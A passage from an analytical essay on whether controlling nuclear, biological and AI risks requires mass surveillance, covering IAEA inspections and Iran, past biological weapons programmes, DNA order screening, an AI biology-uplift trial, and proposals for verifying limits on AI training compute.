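Spillover is harder to find. There is no well-known case of the agency giving its records to tax offices or ordinary police forces, and most of what it holds would be of little use to them. A list of centrifuge workshops does have some value to a commercial rival, and Article 15 of the protocol requires the agency to protect business secrets. The protocol mainly affects nuclear workers, some researchers and the makers of unusual equipment. The US law that implements it requires consent or a warrant before inspectors enter private premises.

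The closest thing to spillover involved a sister organisation, UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. If so, a government used an arms inspection to gather information for a different purpose. That supports the claim that surveillance widens, though the targets were officials of a hostile state and not the Iraqi public.

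The inspectorate has also remained fairly small, with over 275 inspectors according to an IAEA brochure. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports figures that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, gave the Security Council. In 2025, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, an average of about ten days per facility. An earlier IAEA summary, which appears to cover 2018, lists 13,612 days and 1,314 facilities and other locations, so growth over seven years was modest.

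The agency's satellite monitoring has grown much faster. It bought 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at more than 2,800. These images also show whatever lies beside a suspect building, but an analyst looking for a new ventilation stack has no reason to study neighbouring properties.

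The larger weakness is that some countries have not agreed to wider inspection. In 2025 the agency gave its fullest assurance, that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, for 75 states, about two-fifths of those it inspects. The number was the same in 2024. Evaluations were still open for another 63 states that have the protocol allowing wider inspection, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

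The IAEA reported that another 47 states had no protocol in force in mid-2025. Thirteen states still had an old exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material. The exemption suspends both their duty to provide an initial list of material and the agency's right to inspect, so the agency has to rely on their statements that they have almost none. Closing all these gaps requires governments to sign agreements, and more surveillance of the public would not make them do so.

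### Who found the hidden sites

The cases that made the agency's reputation look less flattering when arranged by who had the first lead.

| Hidden work | First lead | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons (1991) | A defector and American intelligence | Photographs, then an account of the whole programme |
| North Korea's plutonium (1992–93) | The agency's own samples, then American satellite pictures | Proof that the declaration was wrong |
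| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran (2002) | An Iranian opposition group | A visit in 2003, and samples containing highly enriched uranium |
| Reactor in eastern Syria (2007) | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles, and a finding in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran (2009) | American, British and French intelligence | Inspection of the plant, which Iran had disclosed a few days before the three governments did |

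North Korea was the only case in which the inspectors found the first clue themselves. The government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Swipe samples showed several batches of different ages, so there had to be more plutonium. American satellite pictures then showed two places where the waste from the separation might be. When the agency asked for a special inspection in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

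Western intelligence services may well have known about the Natanz plant before the opposition group described it publicly. They certainly knew about the Syrian reactor before the agency did. Israel bombed it in September 2007, and the agency did not receive the American evidence until April 2008.

Spies also helped with the later Iranian cases. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel's prime minister publicly named another warehouse, at Turquzabad. The IAEA (2024) records that inspectors used complementary access at Turquzabad in 2019 and at two more undeclared locations in 2020, and found uranium particles at all three.

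A critic could fairly say that the regime only looks narrow. Inspectors can stay inside the nuclear industry because others are bribing officials, intercepting calls and photographing the whole country from above. If finding hidden work requires this, a government that adopts domain control also adopts broad spying, even if a different department perhaps does it.

This argument is right about the dependence on spying but less persuasive about the kind of spying. The publicly known leads came from a defector, satellite pictures of suspicious buildings, stolen documents and long surveillance of particular sites. All of this was aimed at a weapons programme and the people who ran it. Intelligence services don't publish their methods, so some leads may have come from bulk interception of communications. But nothing known about these five cases suggests that finding them required monitoring ordinary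 Iraqis or Syrians.

More spying does not guarantee a better answer. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain, whose intelligence resources far exceeded the IAEA's, claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq before the invasion, reported that they had found no evidence of a revival and that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forged, and they were right. Inspectors who can enter a building are useful partly because they can show that an alarm was false.

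The list is also a poor test of the Additional Protocol, because none of the countries was applying it when the hidden work was discovered. South Korea shows how the protocol can work in a friendlier setting. In 2004, soon after its protocol came into force, the government admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier, in an undeclared experiment. No large secret plant has been found in a country that was applying the protocol. That record would look the same whether the protocol deters such plants, the governments that accept it never wanted a bomb, or a plant exists that nobody has found.

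Relying on intelligence also makes the inspectors dependent on whoever holds it. A government can share information that embarrasses an enemy, withhold information about a friend, or bomb a site before telling the agency about it. These are good reasons for the agency to buy its own satellite images and run its own laboratories, but they don't show that it should watch more people.

### Iran since the bombing

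Iran applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods, the second ending in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its basic safeguards agreement because it had failed for years to explain undeclared material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later.

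The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In November 2025, Grossi told the Board that they had returned to many of the undamaged sites. Iran cancelled the inspection arrangement the next day, and new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped the work again. By June 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had managed to see only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities in recent months, the Bushehr power station.

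The most worrying gap concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The agency had verified 432.9 kg before the attacks and estimated the rest from operating records. At 60 per cent, the stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The uranium would need further enrichment to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90 per cent. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody has been able to check.

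Diplomacy has not reopened the sites. The United States and Iran signed an interim accord in June 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported Grossi's view that complying would require inspections. Two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit anyone. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), considers Security Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the resolution and both have a veto.

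Iran's ambassador argues that the strikes have made safe access "materially impossible". The four Western powers disagree, and told the Board in November that Grossi saw no technical obstacle (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the previous three months.

It's hard to see how broader surveillance would have supplied most of the missing information. The agency knows where it last saw the uranium, and needs to open the containers and measure what is inside. It already watches from above, and early in 2026 its analysts saw vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the material. The pictures didn't show what the vehicles carried. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* quotes President Trump as claiming that "we know everybody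 that's moving" at Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz. Even if that is true, identifying the people there would not show inspectors how much uranium is in the mountain.

Wider surveillance could be more useful if Iran has moved the uranium. As a solid compound, the 440.9 kg would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds, although safe storage would spread it among many containers. Satellites cannot follow it once it is in a van or under a roof. Intercepted calls or an informant might reveal where it went, and both would target the people who handle the uranium. Tracking every vehicle in Iran might also catch the move, but no outside body could do that without the help of the government that is keeping inspectors out.

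The Isfahan plant is the better example for those who want more intelligence. In November 2026, 17 months after Iran declared the plant, the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is inside the bombed tunnel network. But a single visit on the planned date would have answered both questions at the time.

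Iran has its own complaint about how others use inspections, noting that the 2025 bombing started a day after the Board's finding against it. The 2026 attacks came a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. The timing doesn't prove that either report caused an attack, and preventing an Iranian bomb is also the purpose of inspections. But a government that expects its answers to be used to choose targets has a strong reason to stop answering, and more intrusive monitoring would strengthen that reason.

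The agency lost some of this knowledge before the war. Since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it cannot say how many Iran has. A secret enrichment plant would need those machines. If inspectors had kept their access, they would at least know how many centrifuges to look for.

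## Finding covert biological weapons work

If inspectors ever reach the uranium at Isfahan, they can weigh it and compare the result with their records. That check doesn't work for bacteria, because a culture can double within an hour without any delivery. The amount in the freezer may not equal the opening stock plus deliveries minus declared use.

Jonathan Tucker, who inspected Iraqi sites for the UN, explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that a biological weapons plant can be much smaller than a chemical one, because a militarily useful stock weighs kilograms rather than several tons. Vaccine makers, breweries and hospital laboratories use much of the same equipment, so little distinguishes a weapons plant from outside. Traces of anthrax bacteria are also weaker evidence than traces of enriched uranium, whose only innocent source is the nuclear industry, because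 the bacteria live in soil and infect cattle.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it allows work on the same organisms for medicine and other peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors, and if it did, they might have to judge what a scientist intends. The consultants of 1946 hoped to avoid such judgements by making every unauthorised uranium mine illegal.

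### Iraq's growth medium

Iraq said that Al Hakam, a remote site with guard towers and a high fence, made pesticide and a supplement for chicken feed. Inspectors from the UN commission, UNSCOM, saw three scrawny chickens there. In February 1995, French and Russian inspectors argued that the plant lacked the safety equipment a weapons factory would need, and the visit ended without agreement on what the plant was for.

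Purchase records were more informative. Laboratories grow bacteria in a food called growth medium. Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988 alone, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which draws on the inspectors' reports. Iraqi officials said it was for hospital tests, but by their own figures the hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. One year's imports would have lasted them about 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five. Iraq had also bought the medium in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals usually buy packets of up to 1 kg because an opened packet soon spoils.

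The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, a summary of a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, puts Iraq's total imports of growth medium before 1991 at 42 tonnes. Her team found 22 tonnes unused. Iraq claimed that hospitals had used the other 20, but they would have needed a century to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says* reports that when inspectors asked to see either the medium or the paperwork, officials said both had been destroyed in the 1991 uprisings. That article gives an earlier estimate of 33 tons.

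Inspectors could therefore track the food used to grow the bacteria, though not the bacteria themselves. The sellers had held records of their sales since the 1980s, but the UN team didn't write to a handful of governments to ask about sales of biological materials to Iraq until December 1994. Israel supplied documents on 10 tons of these materials that a British company had sold. Without them, according to the news agency JTA, inspectors might have had to clear Iraq. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. It denied putting the agents into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of its military industry, defected.

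Better use of existing information would have exposed this programme years sooner, without surveillance of ordinary Iraqis. An exporter or customs office could have questioned the orders in 1988, and inspectors could have asked for the sales records in 1991.

But the method depended on Iraq having to buy abroad. By 2002 inspectors were warning that Iraq could make its own medium and critical equipment, so export papers would be less useful next time. Governments were also sometimes slow to help, and in 1999 UN inspectors were still waiting for several of them to answer questions about Iraq's foreign purchases. The missing tonnes proved that Iraq had had a programme, but not how large it was. In July 1998 an international team of experts concluded that nobody could verify Iraq's account of what it had made and destroyed.

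After 1995 UNSCOM ran the only international system that has ever monitored a country's biological facilities. It had to cover breweries and university laboratories because Iraq could have misused those too. By 1998 Iraq was filing declarations on 91 sites, and 11 inspectors were tracking 1,335 tagged pieces of equipment. The system relied on cameras, a team based in Baghdad and unannounced visits. Kraatz-Wadsack concludes that this monitoring deterred Iraq from resuming its weapons program, and no evidence of banned work during those years has ever emerged.

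She helped to run the system, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the lack of later evidence is impressive given how thoroughly others searched Iraq after 2003. The system monitored one field of work widely and left the general public alone. It would be hard to copy, because Iraq had lost a war and had to let the inspectors in, and its biotechnology sector was small. At the same ratio of inspectors to sites, a country with a hundred times as many sites would need about 1,100 inspectors, four times as many as the IAEA has for the whole world.

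### The Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected a leak from the plant but couldn't prove it.

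The proof came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's size and purpose. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, went to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later interviewed families in Sverdlovsk, plotted where the victims had been during the day, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant.

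More surveillance of the public would not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, because the government doing the surveillance was the one violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The KGB already watched Soviet citizens closely, and it confiscated hospital records after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. An outside team with the right to see those records and interview the victims' families that year could probably have worked out much of what Meselson's team later found. Without that access, other governments needed insiders who were willing to talk and had somewhere safe to go.

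The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was a private group, and its government wanted to stop crimes like the ones it committed. In November 1989 a lawyer working against the sect disappeared with his wife and baby son, and a relative found an Aum badge in their flat. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. The next month, residents near the sect's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes, and by November police chemists had found a residue of sarin in the soil there. The police planned a large raid for 22 March 1995. Two days before the raid, members released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people.

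Those were chemical attacks, and the police had enough evidence to search the compound months earlier. Local police forces had been slow to share what they knew and wary of investigating a registered religion. Tapping everyone's telephone would have given them more leads, but they were already failing to follow the ones they had.

Aum's biological work is a harder case. In 1993 the sect sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, and the authorities learned that it was anthrax only after the arrests of 1995. Either cameras in every building or a single health inspector with the power to go inside after the complaints might have caught this.

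Japan's response was narrow. A December 1999 law allows surveillance of organisations whose members have committed indiscriminate mass murder, and in practice it covers the sect's successors. These groups have about 1,600 members, roughly one in 75,000 people in Japan. They have to report their assets and their members' names and addresses every three months, and officials may enter their buildings. An independent commission has to renew the measure every three years and has done so each time since 2000. In 2023 the commission also barred Aleph, the largest successor, from using certain buildings or accepting donations because the group had not reported fully.

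The Japanese control has lasted much longer than its first three-year term and has become more intrusive, but it hasn't spread to unrelated groups. It also applies only to people who have already attacked, so nobody could have used it against Aum in 1993.

### Why the convention still has no inspectors

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol for verifying compliance. The chairman's draft of spring 2001 would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of those sites, partly at random, and members could have asked it to investigate suspected violations.

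On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and that the traditional approach to arms control was not workable for biological weapons. The United States reasoned that a country that cheated would leave its secret laboratory out of its declaration, so visits to declared sites would catch few violators while exposing the biodefence work and trade secrets of countries that obeyed. Dozens of other governments, including the members of the European Union, had been ready to finish the text. They knew it was a compromise, but they thought declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and that a weak system was better than none. The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to end the talks.

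Both sides could cite Iraq. Visits to Al Hakam had failed to establish what the site was, which supports Mahley. Kraatz-Wadsack's experience supports the other side, since she found unannounced inspections the most powerful tool her team had. But the draft protocol would not have given inspectors UNSCOM's powers. It offered managed visits that a determined government could prepare for, so the American doubts about detection were reasonable. The objection about secrets was weaker, because the draft had rules to protect them and the chemical industry was already subject to inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

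Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when a conference of members set up a working group. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, says its main achievement was to "break a 21-year-old deadlock". But even if the working group succeeds, it won't send out any inspectors. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed another group to develop possible measures such as mandatory declarations, on-site checks and quick investigations of alleged breaches. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft also proposed raising the convention's permanent staff from four people to seven.

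By the end of August 2026, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. The remaining disputes include the role of consensus in later work and whether verification measures could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States questioned in August. Russia and Iran have also raised objections in recent sessions. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), countries also disagree about transfer controls, with some wanting easier access to biological technology and others insisting on their right to refuse exports.

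Russia's stated position is now the stricter one. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, the Russian news agency Interfax reported. The working group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Bencini has warned that the whole process could collapse without a deal.

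### Checking orders, people and laboratories

Without international inspectors, the main routine checks are on suppliers and licensed laboratories. Synthetic DNA, which many biologists order from specialist companies, is the modern counterpart of Iraq's growth medium. When a company screens an order, software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and staff check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. Most orders go straight through. If a sequence matches, the company asks questions, perhaps of the customer's university, and can refuse or report the order.

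Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily screened DNA orders since 2009. Screening adds to their costs, so competitors that don't screen can sell more cheaply, which is the usual argument for requiring it by law. Screening fails if the software misses a dangerous sequence or if a laboratory can make the DNA itself. Customers dislike showing companies their unpublished designs, though cryptographic screening could reduce how much they have to reveal.

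| Jurisdiction | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework asked federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen | A presidential order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one |
| European Union | The Commission's Biotech Act proposal of December 2025 includes duties on sellers of sensitive DNA and of synthesis machines | A proposal, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments |
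| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 on screening orders and customers | Voluntary |

In early 2026 the American senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar also introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. None of the measures in the table currently imposes a general legal duty to screen every order.

Rules for people and laboratories are firmer. In the United States, anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on an official list must register the laboratory, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The scheme covers a little over 200 institutions and several thousand people. Since 2001, British laboratories have had to notify the government of listed pathogens, and the police can advise on their security and ask who has access. These controls reach very few people, but vetting cannot remove every risk. The FBI concluded that the American anthrax letters of 2001 came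 from an army laboratory scientist who was authorized to handle the bacteria.

Licensing also misses people who don't apply for a licence. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with workers, nearly a thousand mice and freezers full of samples, some labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The company running it sold pregnancy and Covid tests. A congressional committee later criticised the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for declining to test the samples.

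On 31 January 2026, police and FBI agents acting on a tip searched a house in Las Vegas and found refrigerators and containers of unknown liquids. Officials linked the house to the operator of the Reedley laboratory, who had been in custody since October 2023.

Nobody has shown that either site was making weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how well local officials would do against someone trying hard to hide. But a building-code officer and a person who reported something odd exposed sites that federal licensing had missed. Cameras on every street would have shown only the outside of a warehouse and a house. A search of the operator's property links in 2023 might have found the Las Vegas site more than two years earlier, and it would have targeted only one man, who was already under arrest.

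A government could close one gap in oversight without watching the public. American licensing mostly depends on whether a laboratory holds a listed organism or takes federal money, so a privately funded laboratory with no listed organisms may have little contact with any biosafety official. A national register of all laboratories that work with infectious material would cover such laboratories. Bostrom would go further and use licences to discourage biology experiments at home. Either rule would at least make it a violation to run an unregistered laboratory, whatever its purpose.

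### If the work becomes easier

Aum had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks still failed. Much of the fear about AI is that a chatbot could supply the missing skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

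Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) finished the main sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis of the pooled results, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, and the trial was too small to rule out either.

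This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in one summer. It is poor evidence about 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since, and no comparable laboratory trial with newer ones seems to have appeared. It also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who may gain more from the same advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology problems done at a computer, though such accuracy evidently does not ensure that they can get cells to grow in a laboratory.

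The table shows how many plotters could do the work if the skill barrier fell, and how likely a control that stops 99 per cent of attempts would be to stop them all. It uses Bostrom's one-in-a-million guess and invented figures for the share of people with the skill, and it assumes each plotter tries once.

| People able to do the work | Plotters among them | Chance of stopping every one |
|---|---|---|
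| 4 million (one in 2,000) | 4 | 96 per cent |
| 400 million (one in 20) | 400 | 2 per cent |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 8,000 | Practically none |

Even in the second case, the government need not watch all 400 million people. If each of them still needs DNA from a screened company, only that company's customers need checking, and there could be as few of those as before. But the checks have to be more reliable. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all the plotters, the company could miss one in 38 if there are four of them, but only about one in 3,800 if there are 400. Far more people have to be watched only if plotters can also do without the supplier. The necessity claim then becomes much harder to answer for biology, unless early detection of outbreaks and other defences can keep each attack small.

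So it matters a lot whether DNA synthesis stays with a limited number of companies. If a government makes screening compulsory, including for sales of synthesis machines, it has few people to check even if AI makes the laboratory work easier. That is a stronger argument for supplier controls than the present danger from novices, which the 2025 trial suggests was small.

Controlling advice on making biological weapons would reach far more people than controlling the ingredients. DNA companies deal mostly with laboratories, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, who also ask it about their homework, illnesses and marriages. OpenAI and Anthropic already run software that checks conversations with their most capable models for help with biological weapons. This monitoring is private and looks for one kind of content, but it examines messages from users who have no connection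 with biology.

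## Finding hidden AI computing

One way to control AI is to read what people type into chatbots. Another is to cap the computing anyone may use to make a new model, which would leave ordinary users alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two jobs: accounting for everything known data centres do, and making sure nobody has a hidden data centre or a large stock of chips scattered over many sites.

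### Accounting for the known data centres

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the scale of the 2023 model GPT-4, would therefore take one chip about 289,000 days, or 2,900 chips about 100 days.

Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 chips, or a million chip-days over the same period. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 80 per cent of that time, the remaining 200,000 chip-days are too few for a secret run of that size. If they can confirm only 70 per cent, the remaining 300,000 are enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this method compute accounting.

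Inspectors could check the operator's log by rerunning a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. They could also compare the log with power readings or with the data passing between chips. A cruder method is to restrict the cables, allowing fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could then be used to answer users' questions, but not efficiently as part of a larger training run. This method would require access to the building but not to any code.

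Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But their report is a RAND working paper without formal peer review, and many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Governments could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers much sooner, although how well that would work depends on how many people know about the hidden computing and how loyal they are.

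The technical layers could take years. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside existing chips in less than two years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they knew of no significant progress on controls built into chips. They expected that controls able to resist a capable state would take another two to five years, though weaker ones might be ready in months. Until then, inspectors would probably have to stay on site or make sure the chips were off.

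### Following the chips

Larger hidden data centres are easier to find. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about detection with Scher and Thiergart's power figure of about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s.

| Chips in one place | Power needed | Time for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations | How easily governments could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 3 days | Easily |
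| 10,000 | 12 MW | 29 days | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | More than 9 months | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 0.12 MW | About 8 years or more | Perhaps only with great difficulty |

The largest sites have their own substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. A smaller site with 5,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide it. A state could also split a large training run across 20 such sites, linking 100,000 chips in total. Even if this made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

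For this reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors, so inspectors can start their records there and follow each chip through its sale, installation and destruction. Searching buildings would also disturb far more people, because over 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings run classified government networks. Tracking chips is therefore more reliable and narrower, which is good evidence against the claim that control requires surveillance of the whole society, as long as dangerous runs need thousands of chips.

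Chips could also help to verify their own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check in which a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The reply time shows the maximum distance the chip can be from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the secret key that proves the chip's identity, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a different machine close to the server.

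Chips already missing from the records are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for between 35 and 345 of the runs in the example at once. To find missing chips, they propose that governments search several years of sales records, check unusual power use, and interview people who install cooling systems. They also suggest rewards for whistleblowers and sting operations against illegal dealers. Some of this is intrusive, but it is still targeted monitoring because it concerns people who build, sell or run AI computers.

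### When the run gets smaller

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Both reports that Scher co-wrote use an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three every year. After five years it would have fallen by a factor of 243, so the run that now takes 2,900 chips for 100 days would need about 12 chips for the same 100 days.

Each dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing as it did the year before. At roughly $31,000 each, 2,900 chips cost about $90 million. If both trends continued for five years, the hardware for an equally capable model would cost about $100,000.

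The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The plausible range was wide, from five to 14 months. The table applies the threefold rate and both ends of that range to the 2,900-chip run.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after five years | Time until 16 chips are enough | Who would need monitoring after five years |
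|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | About 150 | 8.7 years | Firms and universities with small clusters |
| 3 times | About 12 | 4.7 years | Small firms and a few rich individuals |
| 5.3 times | Less than one | 3.1 years | Anyone with one powerful machine |

At the slowest rate, a regulator would still be dealing with organisations after five years. At the fastest rate, monitoring the whole population's computers might be the only way to find every violation, in which case controlling AI would by then require surveillance of the whole society.

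The middle row may exaggerate the danger from small users. In a 2025 paper on the origins of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they could account for came from methods that help mainly in very large runs, and that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. AI systems that do AI research could also speed up the trend.

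Falling computing requirements also make the known data centres harder to check. After one year at the threefold rate, an equally capable model needs only about 96,000 chip-days. Inspectors at the centre with 10,000 chips would then have to account for more than 90 per cent of its time, up from a little over 70 per cent.

None of this matters much to a government that cares only about the most advanced models of the day, which, as Sastry and colleagues argued, will probably still come from the largest computers. Scher and Thiergart accept that it may then be enough to watch the organisations with very large amounts of computing, and in a favourable future perhaps only the world's 50 largest data centres. This is a good reason to leave small users alone if the aim is to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. It is less helpful against a fixed danger, because a model skilled enough to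 design a pathogen is still dangerous after better models exist elsewhere.

Better defences could reduce the fixed danger, as Buterin hopes, but Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders would be ready in time. For example, engineers may eventually secure every power grid against AI-assisted hacking, but capable attackers could appear first. They also call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They give biological weapons as a possible example, but their confidence rests more on judgement than on evidence.

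Limits on training also come too late for a dangerous model already in circulation. If such a model were small enough to run on a laptop, Scher and Thiergart accept that governments might have to monitor laptops too. Limiting training earlier could therefore require less surveillance.

### A treaty that would watch researchers too

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would try to stop the computing requirement from falling. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so. They think that might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions.

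The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in the example above. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can see the code and the data. Smaller runs need no permission. The treaty's technical body may allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The draft treats unauthorised development beyond these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors need not prove intent, as with uranium mines under the 1946 plan.

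Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility, but could still own them and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of anything more powerful than one H100, in case buyers combined small lots into a large cluster.

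Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. They assume less precise arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier example. The two-year wait is meant to make cheating impractical. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year of progress, and in under three months after two years.

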